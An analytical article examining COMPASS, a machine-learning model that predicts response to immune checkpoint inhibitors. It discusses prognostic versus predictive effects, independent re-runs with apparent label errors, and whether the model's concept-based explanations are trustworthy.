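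The difference between the trial's two groups could also have contributed to the gap, if the 298 patients came from both. But even if every predicted responder came from the untreated group and every predicted non-responder from the platinum-treated group, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 21 points, less than half of what the developers found. Several such differences together might explain much more of it.

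Statisticians can reduce this problem by comparing patients who are alike in other ways. COMPASS's developers could only partly do this, because the cohorts recorded age, sex and tumour stage inconsistently. Stage matters less in this trial because all the patients had advanced disease. Adjusting for liver metastases and general health would matter more.

COMPASS has arguably learned something about treatment, because metastatic tumours rarely shrink on their own, and a model that correctly predicts shrinkage is predicting more than the natural course of the disease. But Novacescu, Musta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* that healthier patients also respond more often to chemotherapy. A model could therefore predict response to atezolizumab fairly well without helping doctors choose between atezolizumab and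 chemotherapy.

### Two trials with identical treated patients

Two invented trials show why IMvigor210 can't answer this question. Each randomly assigns patients to an ICI or chemotherapy, after COMPASS has scored them all. In both trials, patients on the ICI have the same survival that the developers reported. The hazard ratios are calculated assuming constant death rates, and a value below 1 means a lower death rate on the ICI.

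| Trial and patients | Alive at one year on the ICI | Alive at one year on chemotherapy | Hazard ratio, ICI against chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker is predictive** | | | |
| Predicted responders | 86% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Predicted non-responders | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| **Marker is only prognostic** | | | |
| Predicted responders | 86% | 81% | 0.70 |
| Predicted non-responders | 40% | 27% | 0.70 |

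In the predictive trial, the ICI more than doubles one-year survival for predicted responders and does nothing for the others, so doctors could give the others chemotherapy without shortening their survival. In the prognostic trial, the ICI reduces the death rate by 30 percent in everyone, and predicted responders live longer than the others on either treatment. Switching predicted non-responders to chemotherapy in that trial would lead to 13 more deaths per hundred patients in the first year.

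Someone who saw only the ICI column could not tell which trial it came from, and IMvigor210 has only that column. According to Consultant360, COMPASS's developers acknowledge that without patients on other treatments, they could not separate predictive from prognostic effects. This limitation applies to the 16 cohorts as a whole, including the bladder trial.

If COMPASS turned out to be purely prognostic, a low score would be a reason to give treatment rather than withhold it. In the prognostic trial, the relative benefit is the same for everyone, but predicted non-responders gain 13 percentage points of survival and predicted responders gain only 5. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that a prognostic marker can guide treatment in such cases because patients at higher risk have more to gain. His argument is mainly about treatments that don't target a particular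 molecule, so it may apply less to a PD-L1 drug.

### The interaction test

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know whether the benefit of the drug differs between predicted responders and predicted non-responders. The standard method uses a survival model with a treatment-by-marker interaction, which *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes:

hazard = h₀ × e^(b₁T + b₂M + b₃TM)

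T is 1 for a patient on the ICI and 0 for one on chemotherapy. M is 1 for a predicted responder and 0 otherwise, and h₀ is the death rate of predicted non-responders on chemotherapy. TIDE's developers used an equation of the same form, but with T-cell levels in place of treatment.

The term b₁ measures what the drug does for predicted non-responders, and b₂ measures how much better predicted responders do on chemotherapy, which is the prognostic effect. The interaction, b₃, is the extra effect of the drug in predicted responders. In the invented trials, the values are:

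| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker is predictive | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| Marker is only prognostic | −0.36 | −1.80 | 0 |

When everyone takes the ICI, T is always 1, so the two kinds of patient differ by b₂ + b₃. That sum is −1.80 in both trials. For IMvigor210 it is the logarithm of 1/4.7, or −1.55. Any split of that sum between b₂ and b₃ fits the data equally well.

The true split is probably somewhere in between, since almost every marker is partly prognostic and partly predictive, according to *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers*. If the −1.55 were split evenly between the two effects, the drug's hazard ratio in predicted responders would be 0.46 times its hazard ratio in the others. The marker would still be valuable, but much less impressive than the 4.7 makes it look.

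Detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a treatment effect of the same size, according to Novacescu and colleagues. They give an example from IMvigor211, a later trial in which 931 platinum-treated patients received either atezolizumab or chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.90) among patients with a tumour mutational burden at or above the median, and 1.00 (0.75 to 1.32) among those below it. The evidence that the treatment effect differs between the two groups is suggestive at best, because the ratio of their hazard ratios is 0.68 with an interval of about 0.46 to 1.02 (P = 0.06).

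### What happened to PD-L1

The same thing happened earlier with PD-L1 staining, for the same drug and the same cancer. In the 2016 report on IMvigor210, platinum-treated patients with the most PD-L1 on their immune cells lived a median of 11.4 months, compared with 7.9 months for the whole group. Rosenberg and his co-authors thought atezolizumab was the likely reason, because PD-L1 didn't seem to be associated with the known risk factors in their data. They added that only randomised trials could properly separate the drug's effect from a difference in prognosis.

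IMvigor211 was such a trial. *Atezolizumab versus chemotherapy* (Powles, Duran and van der Heijden, 2018) reported that atezolizumab did not significantly lengthen survival in the patients with high PD-L1. Their median survival was 11.1 months on atezolizumab and 10.6 on chemotherapy, compared with 8.6 and 8.0 months among all patients. So high PD-L1 was associated with longer survival on either treatment. The single-arm trial had shown this only in patients on atezolizumab, where it looked like a benefit from the drug.

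Thomas Powles, who led the trial, called PD-L1 "a classic prognostic, not predictive, biomarker", according to the medical news site MDedge. MDedge reports hazard ratios of 0.87 with high PD-L1 and 0.84 without. Their ratio is 1.04, with an interval of roughly 0.72 to 1.50, which gives no sign of an interaction but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Novacescu and colleagues are more cautious than Powles. Their review of the randomised bladder cancer trials found an inconsistent and at best modest predictive signal.

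COMPASS might do better than PD-L1, since the survival gap between its patient groups is wider and it draws on far more than one protein. But many of its concepts measure immune activity, as PD-L1 on immune cells partly does, so they could provide the same prognostic information.

Researchers may be able to find out without treating new patients. *Molecular heterogeneity in urothelial carcinoma and determinants of clinical benefit* (2024) describes tumour profiles, including RNA sequencing, from 2,803 patients in four randomised trials of atezolizumab. For trials that compared the drug with a treatment that contained no ICI, researchers could run COMPASS unchanged on data from both arms and estimate b₃ directly.

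## Independent re-runs of COMPASS

Two independent teams published re-runs of COMPASS in April 2026, three months before the *Nature Medicine* article. Hashim and colleagues retrained the model on eight of its 16 cohorts, and it ranked patients better than any of the earlier signatures. Liang and colleagues, led from the University of New South Wales in Sydney, ran the already trained models on three new cohorts, where they did no better than chance. This second result is less conclusive because patients in one cohort also took other cancer drugs and the labels in another are probably wrong.

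### Retraining on eight cohorts

Hashim and colleagues partially fine-tuned the developers' pretrained model, using its default settings. They left out each cohort in turn, as the developers had done, but had less training data. When they left out the bladder cohort, for example, only 602 patients remained. They ran the whole test four times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and averaged the results.

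The table compares COMPASS and the team's own extension, BioCOMPASS, with the best of the 22 earlier methods on each measure.

| Measure | COMPASS | BioCOMPASS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.628 (T-cell-inflamed profile) |
| Accuracy | 63.1% | 70.0% | 65.6% (18-gene interferon gamma score) |
| F1 | 46.7% | 54.0% | 48.3% (T-cell-inflamed profile) |

The AUC supports the developers' claim that COMPASS beats older methods. COMPASS scored the responder higher in about 71 of 100 pairs of a responder and a non-responder, compared with 63 for the best signature. Fifteen of the 22 methods had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.63, and COMPASS beat the best of them by more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the fifteen. NetBio and IMPRES both had AUCs of 0.56, and TIDE had 0.48.

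However, two signatures were more accurate than COMPASS: the interferon gamma score and a score for cell-killing immune genes (64.6 percent). Predicting that nobody responds would probably have been more accurate too, since the team's random forest, which almost always predicted no response, was 66.5 percent accurate. Consultant360 reports that COMPASS was 8.5 percent more accurate than the next-best method in the developers' test. This re-run does not reproduce that lead, though the smaller training set may explain some of the difference.

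COMPASS also did poorly on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so correct predictions that a patient will not respond do not count toward the score. In the earlier example with 1,133 patients, the cautious and balanced models are equally accurate, but their F1 scores are 20 and 59 percent.

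The trivial rule for F1 is to predict that everyone responds, which gives 100 percent recall and precision equal to the response rate. Judging from the forest's accuracy, about a third of patients responded in the average York cohort, so this rule would have an F1 of roughly 50 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for COMPASS.

### Good ranking with a bad cut-off

A model can rank patients fairly well and still classify them badly if its scores are too high or too low in a new cohort. In this invented example, a difference in laboratory methods adds 0.2 to every score at the second hospital.

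| | Responders' scores | Non-responders' scores | AUC | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 | 100% |
| Hospital 2 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 1 | 60% |

The ranking is perfect at both hospitals, but the second hospital would wrongly expect two patients to respond. It could fix this by raising its cut-off to 0.7, if it had enough patients with known outcomes to see the problem.

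Something like this seems to have happened in the York test. When the random seed changed, the 95 percent interval for COMPASS's AUC was 2.9 percentage points either side of the average, compared with 5.4 points for accuracy. In the four largest cohorts, the interval for recall was 15.4 points either side. Retraining the same model on the same patients could therefore change the share of responders it found a lot, while changing how it ranked the patients much less.

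These intervals cover only the random choices in training. They don't show how much the results would change with different patients, which is a larger source of uncertainty in small cohorts.

### How much BioCOMPASS adds

BioCOMPASS scored higher than COMPASS on all three measures, and its accuracy of 70.0 percent was above the roughly 66.5 percent achieved by predicting that no patient responds. The gain in AUC was small, and the two models' intervals overlap (0.723 to 0.749 for BioCOMPASS and 0.681 to 0.739 for COMPASS). The biggest improvement was in the four smallest cohorts, where F1 rose from 39.6 to 52.9 percent.

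Hashim and colleagues also removed each of their four additions in turn, to find out which ones mattered. The results are strange.

| Version | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BioCOMPASS with all four additions | 70.0% | 0.736 |
| Without the treatment gate | 72.1% | 0.642 |
| Without pathway consistency | 72.2% | 0.675 |
| Without concept alignment | 72.5% | 0.681 |
| Without auxiliary tasks | 72.6% | 0.683 |
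| COMPASS, with none of them | 63.1% | 0.710 |

Removing any one addition made the model more accurate but lowered its AUC by 0.05 to 0.09 and its F1 by 1.5 to 5.8 points. The main reason to keep each addition is its effect on AUC.

But the AUCs are also hard to reconcile. A model with three of the additions did worse than COMPASS, which has none, while a model with all four did better. That could happen if the additions only work in combination. A simpler explanation is that the runs weren't comparable, since the team used five random seeds for the versions missing one addition and four for COMPASS and the full model. Running all six versions with the same seeds and settings would show which explanation is right.

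A separate test also casts doubt on the idea that the treatment gate drives the improvement. The team left all patients on one type of treatment, such as PD-L1 drugs, out of the training data. The gate then had no examples of that type to learn from, although it might have learned about the PD-1 and CTLA-4 combination from patients who received each drug type alone. BioCOMPASS still had a higher AUC than COMPASS (0.769 compared with 0.745), so the gain in this test probably came from the other additions or from chance.

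### The released models on three new cohorts

Liang and colleagues downloaded the linear and partially fine-tuned versions of COMPASS that the developers had trained on all their cohorts, and ran both without retraining on patients from three other studies. A hospital that started using COMPASS today would do something similar.

The 95 percent ranges in this table are calculated from the AUCs and the numbers of responders that the team lists.

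| Cohort | Listed responders | AUC, linear version | AUC, partial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, 16 patients | 5 | 0.55 (0.23 to 0.87) | 0.55 (0.23 to 0.87) |
| Melanoma, 48 patients | 22 | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52) | 0.48 (0.31 to 0.65) |
| Lung cancer, 61 patients | 41 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) | 0.45 (0.29 to 0.61) |

None of the six results is clearly better than 0.5. The ranges come from a common formula for the standard error of an AUC, where A is the AUC, m the number of responders and n the number of non-responders:

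SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random responders both outscore the same non-responder. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that one responder outscores two random non-responders. For the smallest cohort, A is 0.55, m is 5 and n is 11, which makes Q₁ 0.379 and Q₂ 0.390:

SE = √[(0.248 + 4 × 0.077 + 10 × 0.088) / 55] = 0.16

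The 95 percent range for the AUC is 0.23 to 0.87, about two standard errors either way, so COMPASS could be useless or excellent for patients like these. Five responders and 11 non-responders make only 55 pairs, and each responder is in 11 of them. Moving one responder from the lowest score to the highest would have raised the AUC by 0.20.

Another fixed score, IKCScore, had an AUC of 0.89 in the same 16 patients. Its developers built it for lung cancer, so it may have picked up a signal there that COMPASS missed. Its AUCs in the other two cohorts were 0.52 and 0.58, so the 0.89 could also be partly luck.

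### Melanoma patients on MAPK inhibitors

The melanoma cohort comes from a 2020 study by Ribas and colleagues, who combined a PD-L1 drug with drugs that inhibit MAPK signalling, a pathway that drives the growth of many melanomas. MAPK inhibitors can shrink a melanoma without an ICI. If COMPASS gave a low score to an immune-desert tumour that then shrank because of the MAPK inhibitor, the prediction counted as wrong in the benchmark, even though COMPASS may have been right that the ICI would not work.

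Suppose COMPASS has an AUC of 0.71 for responses that the ICI caused and 0.5 for those that the MAPK inhibitor caused. If half of the responders belong to each group, the overall AUC is about 0.61, which is within the range for the partial version but outside the range for the linear version. The linear version's AUC of 0.36 would also require bad luck, or a tendency for MAPK inhibitors to work best in the tumours that COMPASS scores lowest.

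Liang and colleagues instead attribute the poor results in this cohort to a high class imbalance, meaning that one outcome was much more common than the other, and cite a ratio of 0.85. But that ratio is the smaller group divided by the larger, so 0.85 means that the groups are nearly equal (22 responders and 26 non-responders) and imbalance can't explain the poor results.

They also conclude that NetBio outperformed COMPASS. NetBio had an advantage because the team retrained it on each new cohort, leaving out one patient at a time and predicting that patient's response. In the melanoma cohort, it got a perfect score on every measure. The team suspects overfitting, but an overfitted model usually does worse on patients it hasn't trained on. Perfect predictions for 48 patients suggest that their outcomes leaked into the training. This could happen if the pipeline used all 48 patients to choose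 pathways before leaving any out. NetBio's AUC of 0.56 in the York test is much more believable.

IRNet, a neural network built around known pathways, is a fairer comparison because the team ran it without retraining. It scored 0.69 in the smaller lung cohort and 0.61 in the melanoma cohort, better than COMPASS in both, but the cohorts have too few patients to be sure that IRNet performs better.

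### Errors in the F1 column

The results table in Liang and colleagues labels its F1 scores as macro averages, but several of them can't be. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one calculated with responders as the positive class and the other with non-responders.

One result is for TNBC-ICI, a breast cancer model that the team tried on the 16 lung patients. The table lists an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 of 0. That accuracy means 11 correct predictions, which is what a model would get by predicting that no patient will respond. Such a model would have an F1 of 0 for responders and 0.81 for non-responders, so its macro F1 would be 0.41. A macro F1 of 0 would require every prediction to be wrong.

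Another is for the partial version of COMPASS in the larger lung cohort, with an F1 of 0.52 and an accuracy of 0.48. With two classes, macro F1 can't be higher than accuracy. For a given accuracy, macro F1 is highest when the correct predictions are split evenly between responders and non-responders, where it equals accuracy.

The column makes sense if it contains the F1 for responders only. This is more than a labelling quibble, because the responder F1 and the accuracy together reveal how many responders a model found. In the melanoma cohort, the partial version had an accuracy of 0.50, so it was right about 24 patients and wrong about 24. Its F1 was 0.08:

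2TP / (2TP + 24) = 0.08, which gives TP = 1

The model correctly identified one of the 22 responders and 23 of the 26 non-responders. It predicted a response in only four of the 48 patients and was wrong about three of them. A lower cut-off would have found more responders, but because the AUC was 0.48, it would also have misclassified non-responders as responders at about the same rate.

The same calculation for the other five results gives these counts:

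| Cohort and version | Correct predictions | Responders found | Non-responders wrongly predicted to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller lung cohort, linear | 7 of 16 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Smaller lung cohort, partial | 8 of 16 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Melanoma, linear | 20 of 48 | 2 of 22 | 8 of 26 |
| Larger lung cohort, linear | 17 of 61 | 7 of 41 | 10 of 20 |
| Larger lung cohort, partial | 29 of 61 | 17 of 41 | 8 of 20 |

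The last row shows a serious problem, because the study that supplied the larger lung cohort had fewer than 17 responders.

### The wrong labels in the larger lung cohort

A response rate of 41 in 61 would be extraordinarily high for lung cancer. Poddubskaya, Suntsova and colleagues, who collected the data in Moscow, report 15 responders in *Biomarkers of success of anti-PD-(L)1 immunotherapy* (2024). They defined response the same way as the COMPASS study, and Liang and colleagues set out to use the same definition.

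The Moscow study's cohort had 41 men and 20 women, the same numbers that the benchmark lists for responders and non-responders. The study also recorded 41 events in its analysis of how long patients lived without progression. The benchmark's count of 41 responders may come from either of these figures, or from counting patients with stable disease as responders.

The benchmark seems to have used the correct labels elsewhere. For IRNet, the team split the cohort by drug and listed the ratio of the smaller outcome group to the larger as 0.26 for PD-1 drugs and 0.75 for PD-L1 drugs. The 54 patients on PD-1 drugs must then have split into 11 and 43, and the seven on PD-L1 drugs into 3 and 4. If 11 patients responded in the first group and four in the second, the total is 15, as in the Moscow study. No combination of these splits gives a total of 41.

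So the team probably scored IRNet against the right outcomes and COMPASS against the wrong ones. How much that matters depends on where the 41 came from:

- If the "responders" were the men, the COMPASS result has nothing to do with treatment response.
- If they were the patients with a recorded event, the labels were close to backwards, and the linear version's AUC of 0.31 would become 0.69 when reversed.
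- If they included patients with stable disease, the benchmark tested COMPASS on an outcome it was not trained to predict.

This cohort's COMPASS results shouldn't count for or against the model until someone rescores the patients. Rescoring would be easy because the gene activity data and the benchmark's code are both public, and COMPASS can score the patients in less than 30 seconds.

COMPASS might still perform poorly with the correct labels, though. IRNet's AUC was only 0.32 among the patients on PD-1 drugs, for whom its labels appear to be right. Poddubskaya and colleagues tested older signatures on the whole cohort, and these did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.56 for the T-cell-inflamed profile and 0.55 for TIDE. Only 26 of the 61 patients took a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug alone. The rest took combinations, so some of their tumours may have shrunk because of another drug, as in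 the melanoma cohort.

The Moscow team's own five-part signature scored 0.73, but the team had chosen its parts from 403 candidates using these same patients. The signature scored 0.87 in the benchmark's 16-patient lung cohort, which somewhat supports the idea that lung-specific signatures work there.

Without the larger lung cohort, the benchmark has 64 patients. The average of the partial version's two remaining AUCs, with more weight on the more precise one, is about 0.50, with a 95 percent range of 0.35 to 0.64. That is still worse than the 0.71 from York. But almost four-fifths of the weight comes from the melanoma patients on MAPK inhibitors. Without them, only the 16-patient cohort remains, and it is too small to tell a good model from a bad one.

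### How both teams could be right

COMPASS may rank patients moderately well when the data resemble its training data and poorly otherwise. The York and Sydney tests differed in how closely their data resembled the training data, in several ways.

All eight York cohorts were among the 16 that the developers used, so their outcomes may have influenced the model's design, and an AUC of 0.71 may somewhat overstate its performance. The three Sydney cohorts did not influence the design.

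The York data were also more uniform. CRI iAtlas had run the same software on the raw reads from all eight cohorts, according to Hashim and colleagues. The model could therefore learn from seven cohorts and predict the eighth without any change in processing. The developers also processed their 16 cohorts with a single pipeline, according to PyPI. Liang and colleagues used their own pipeline, so the released models were applied to data that may have been processed differently from their training data.

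One possible difference is that Liang and colleagues took the logarithm of the data twice. They applied the usual log(x + 1) step before giving the data to COMPASS, and they describe this as the original procedure. But the instructions on PyPI specify plain transcripts per million and don't mention a logarithm, and the current tool from Zitnik Lab loads preprocessing data along with the model's weights, so the software may already take the logarithm itself. Values of 9 and 999 become 2.3 and 6.9 after one logarithm, but 1.2 and 2.1 after two, so the most active genes would stand out far less than they did in training. Running the developers' example patients through the benchmark's code would test this guess.

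A uniform shift in the scores would lower accuracy but not change the AUC, as in the example with two hospitals. The distortion has to differ between patients in the same cohort to push the AUC towards 0.5. Old or badly preserved tissue can cause this, because RNA breaks down at different rates in different samples. Poddubskaya and colleagues used tissue fixed in formalin and stored in wax, and DNA from ten of the 61 samples was too poor to sequence. Preservation can't be the whole explanation, because patients in the atezolizumab bladder trial also supplied preserved samples, and their survival differed widely between the groups COMPASS sorted them into.

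Five of the eight York cohorts were melanoma, so a model predicting one of them could learn from four others. None of the eight was lung cancer. When Hashim and colleagues left out a whole cancer at a time, COMPASS's average AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, so an unfamiliar cancer alone would probably not reduce its predictions to chance.

The extra drugs, doubtful labels and small samples could account for most of the gap between the two studies. That is a reason to give the Sydney result less weight, but it isn't evidence that COMPASS works on new cohorts. The York result is encouraging about ranking, but it comes from cohorts the developers already knew.

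### Testing the current version

Both teams tested the version of COMPASS that was public before the journal article, so their results may not apply exactly to later releases. As of August 2026, Zitnik Lab's page still lists the clinical accuracy of its COMPASS tool as unvalidated.

Repeating the developers' main test should now be easier than it was for the York team, because the PyPI page describes both an archive of all 16 cohorts and notebooks that run the leave-one-cohort-out test. A full re-run would give the scores for COMPASS and its rivals as well as the gains.

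A test on new patients would be stronger, but it would need more patients than the Sydney team had. If 30 percent respond and the true AUC is 0.71, measuring the AUC to within 0.10 takes about 135 patients, all correctly labeled and preferably treated with an ICI alone. Measuring it to within 0.05, enough to distinguish COMPASS from a signature with an AUC of 0.63, takes about 540.

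## Whether the model's explanations can be trusted

COMPASS could predict responses accurately and still give wrong explanations for them. Its developers present these explanations as personalised response maps, which show the biological processes linked to response or resistance in one patient's tumour. The concept layer makes the maps possible, because anyone with the concept scores and the classifier's weights can calculate how much each concept raised or lowered a prediction.

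The table below compares an average patient with an invented melanoma patient who has an inflamed tumour but a low predicted chance of response. It assumes that the classifier only adds up weighted scores, so each effect is the weight multiplied by the difference between the two patients' scores.

| Concept | Weight | This patient | Average patient | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer T cells | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
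| TGF-β signalling | −1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| B cells | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With a starting value of −0.7, the average patient has a sum of −0.4 and a 40 percent chance of response. The three effects add up to −0.5, which lowers this patient's sum to −0.9 and the chance of response to 29 percent. The tumour has plenty of killer T cells, but strong TGF-β signalling and a shortage of B cells outweigh them.

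The explanation depends on which tumour the patient's tumour is compared with. This patient's shortage of B cells appears only in comparison with a typical tumour. Compared with a tumour with scores of 0, the patient's B cells would have an effect of +0.1 and look slightly helpful.

The older Zitnik Lab page shows a sample output for a predicted responder, with killer T cells (0.85) and natural killer cells (0.72) among the top concepts. It labels these numbers importance scores but doesn't explain how the tool calculates them. If they are the concept scores, they describe what is in the tumour, and a reader would still need the weights to see what raised the prediction.

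### Explaining the exceptions

The developers used COMPASS to look for reasons why some patients defied expectations. Some inflamed tumours that did not respond had gene activity linked to processes that hold back an immune attack, according to Harvard's announcement on ecancer. Consultant360 lists four findings from the response maps:

- TGF-β signalling, which can suppress immune cells
- endothelial exclusion, in which the cells lining blood vessels keep T cells out
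- dysfunction of CD4 T cells, which help other immune cells do their work
- a deficiency of B cells, which make antibodies and can help activate T cells

In responders with immune-desert tumours, gene activity often suggested other types of immune activity, which Harvard doesn't name.

All of this is biologically plausible, but with 43 concepts to choose from, it is easy to find a plausible explanation once the outcome is known. If the concepts varied independently and had nothing to do with response, about 89 percent of patients would still have at least one concept score in the least favourable 5 percent. Real concepts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still high. A good check would be whether the same four features were less common in inflamed tumours that responded. Neither Harvard's announcement nor Consultant360 includes that comparison.

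Harvard describes the links in inflamed tumours as correlations, and Zitnik suggests using the results to generate hypotheses. The Zitnik Lab news item *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026) goes further and says the model highlights "the biology driving that response". That is true only if the predictions depend on the concepts, the concepts measure what their names suggest, and the named processes affect whether the drug works.

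### Whether the predictions depend on the concepts

Some models have concepts but hardly use them to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of concept bottleneck models, includes one, ECBM, that predicts an image's label from the image itself. Its concepts could look sensible and still be irrelevant to the prediction.

In COMPASS, gene activity can reach the classifier only through the concept layer. But one of the 44 values in that layer represents the cancer type. A patient with a cancer that rarely responds could get a low prediction mostly because of the cancer type. A map explaining that prediction would overstate the role of the tumour's biology if it left the cancer type out.

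A researcher can test whether COMPASS uses a particular concept by changing that concept's score and running the classifier again. Lowering the invented patient's TGF-β score from 1.9 to the average of 1.0 raises the predicted chance of response from 29 to 50 percent. This shows that the model uses the TGF-β score, but it doesn't mean that a drug blocking TGF-β would give the patient a 50 percent chance of responding.

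A more demanding test is to replace the model's concept scores with true values, such as a pathologist's cell counts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats this kind of intervention as a test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. If it does, more accurate concept values should improve its predictions.

The test can expose problems that don't show up in accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on artificial data. Both predicted the concepts and the final answer with about 99 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on those values, but the other was 30 percentage points less accurate because its classifier had relied on extra information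 in the predicted scores.

Neither Harvard's announcement nor Consultant360 mentions a test like this for COMPASS. Testing every concept this way would be hard. Cell counts could provide true values for B cells, but TGF-β signalling has no equally simple measurement. Researchers would also have to convert each measurement to COMPASS's scale.

An explanation can also depend on the random weights a model starts training with. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) studied P-NET, a network built around known genes and pathways that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. Its data came from 1,013 patients, almost as many as COMPASS had for fine-tuning. They trained P-NET 50 more times on the same data with different starting weights. It predicted about as well each time, but the importance of many genes and pathways changed.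 In another model, DTox, the correlation between the importance scores from two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some runs gave nearly opposite explanations.

Researchers also trained P-NET on shuffled outcomes, which removed any real link between the patients' data and their outcomes. Some genes and pathways, including the well-known cancer gene TP53, still looked important across repeated runs because of their position in the network. The androgen receptor gene, which has a known role in prostate cancer, looked much more important when P-NET was trained on the real outcomes than on shuffled ones.

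COMPASS's developers could run the same two checks. If a patient's map changed substantially between training runs, doctors shouldn't rely on any single version. If B cells looked just as important after the developers shuffled the responses, that importance would reflect COMPASS's structure more than the biology of cancer.

### Whether a concept measures what its name suggests

Most concept bottleneck models learn from examples with known concept values, such as thousands of photographs labelled "black wings" or "no black wings". The usual joint training minimises a combined loss:

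loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how much errors in the concepts count. Parisini and colleagues found that lowering it produced more information leakage, in which a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. When λ is 0, concept scores can carry any information that helps the model predict.

During fine-tuning, COMPASS has no way to check its concepts against outside measurements, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Its curated gene lists give the concepts some connection to their names, but attention mixes information between genes before the lists are applied, and training rewards any mixture that improves the prediction.

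Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. It may learn to store clues about spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

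COMPASS's B-cell score could mislead in a similar way. Lymph nodes are full of B cells, so a sample from a tumour in a lymph node may score highly even if few B cells are attacking the cancer. If patients whose cancer has spread only to lymph nodes tend to do better, the score would help predict response, and the map would show B cells as the reason, although they may have played little part.

Leakage is measurable when the true concept values are available. Parisini and colleagues use this formula for each concept, counting negative results as 0:

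leakage = [I(score, response) − I(true value, response)] / H(response)

H is the initial uncertainty about response. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the invented example below, 50 of 100 patients respond, so H is 1 bit.

| Way of dividing the patients | Responders in the high group | Responders in the low group | Mutual information |
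|---|---|---|---|
| True number of B cells | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.03 |
| Model's B-cell score | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.28 |

The leakage is 0.25. The "B-cell" score predicts response much better than the B cells do, so it must contain something else.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak hidden information, so a good match between COMPASS's concepts and real cell counts would not rule this out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to reduce each concept to yes or no before it reaches the classifier. That leaves much less room for hidden information, but in COMPASS it would also discard useful detail, such as whether a tumour has a few T cells or many.

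Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because a list of concepts is rarely complete. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a leaky model was 73 percent accurate, compared with 48 percent for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two models also used the concepts in much the same way. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for a species, compared with 4.5 for two separately trained copies of the model without leakage.

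However, that leaky model had been trained to make predictions with the true concept values filled in. Without this step, the overlap fell to 2.0 out of five. COMPASS's fine-tuning function receives no true concept values, so it can't train this way. The argument also works better for prediction than for biology. A doctor may reasonably accept a leaky score if it predicts well, but a laboratory could waste years studying B cells if the useful signal came from somewhere else.

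BioCOMPASS's concept alignment, which matches the concepts to outside estimates, uses this loss:

loss = ‖CW − B‖²

C contains the concept scores, B contains the outside estimates, and W contains learned weights that can combine all 44 concepts to match each estimate. If the plasma-cell and killer T-cell scores swapped names, the corresponding weights in W could be swapped too, and the loss would stay the same. So the alignment encourages the concepts as a group to contain the right information, but it doesn't force each one to match its name. Comparing each concept directly with its own measurement would be stricter.

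Accurate predictions don't show that COMPASS's concepts are named correctly. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) took 15 medical models built around known biological pathways and replaced the real links between genes and pathways with random ones, keeping the same number of connections. None of the models became significantly worse, and three improved. The random versions also found known disease genes. In one model, DeepKEGG, 21 of the top 100 features were related to tumours with the real pathways and 20 with the random ones.

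One way to test COMPASS's explanations would be to shuffle the genes among its 132 signatures and retrain it. If the shuffled model predicted just as well, COMPASS's accuracy would not be evidence for its biological labels. Clearly worse predictions would at least show that the original gene groups help it predict.

### Little overlap with other models

We could trust the models' explanations more if different models found the same biology. Liang and colleagues looked for this agreement in the three new cohorts from their benchmark. For COMPASS, they averaged each gene's importance across patients and kept the genes at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. They then searched four databases for pathways in which those genes were unusually common.

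This produced 15 pathways for COMPASS, 23 for IRNet and 38 for NetBio. Liang and colleagues class only these three of the benchmark's bulk-RNA models as adaptive, meaning that the important features depend on the patients tested. The three lists had no pathways in common. If the databases contained 3,000 pathways, random lists of 15 and 38 would share at least one only about 17 percent of the time, so the models agreed no more than expected by chance.

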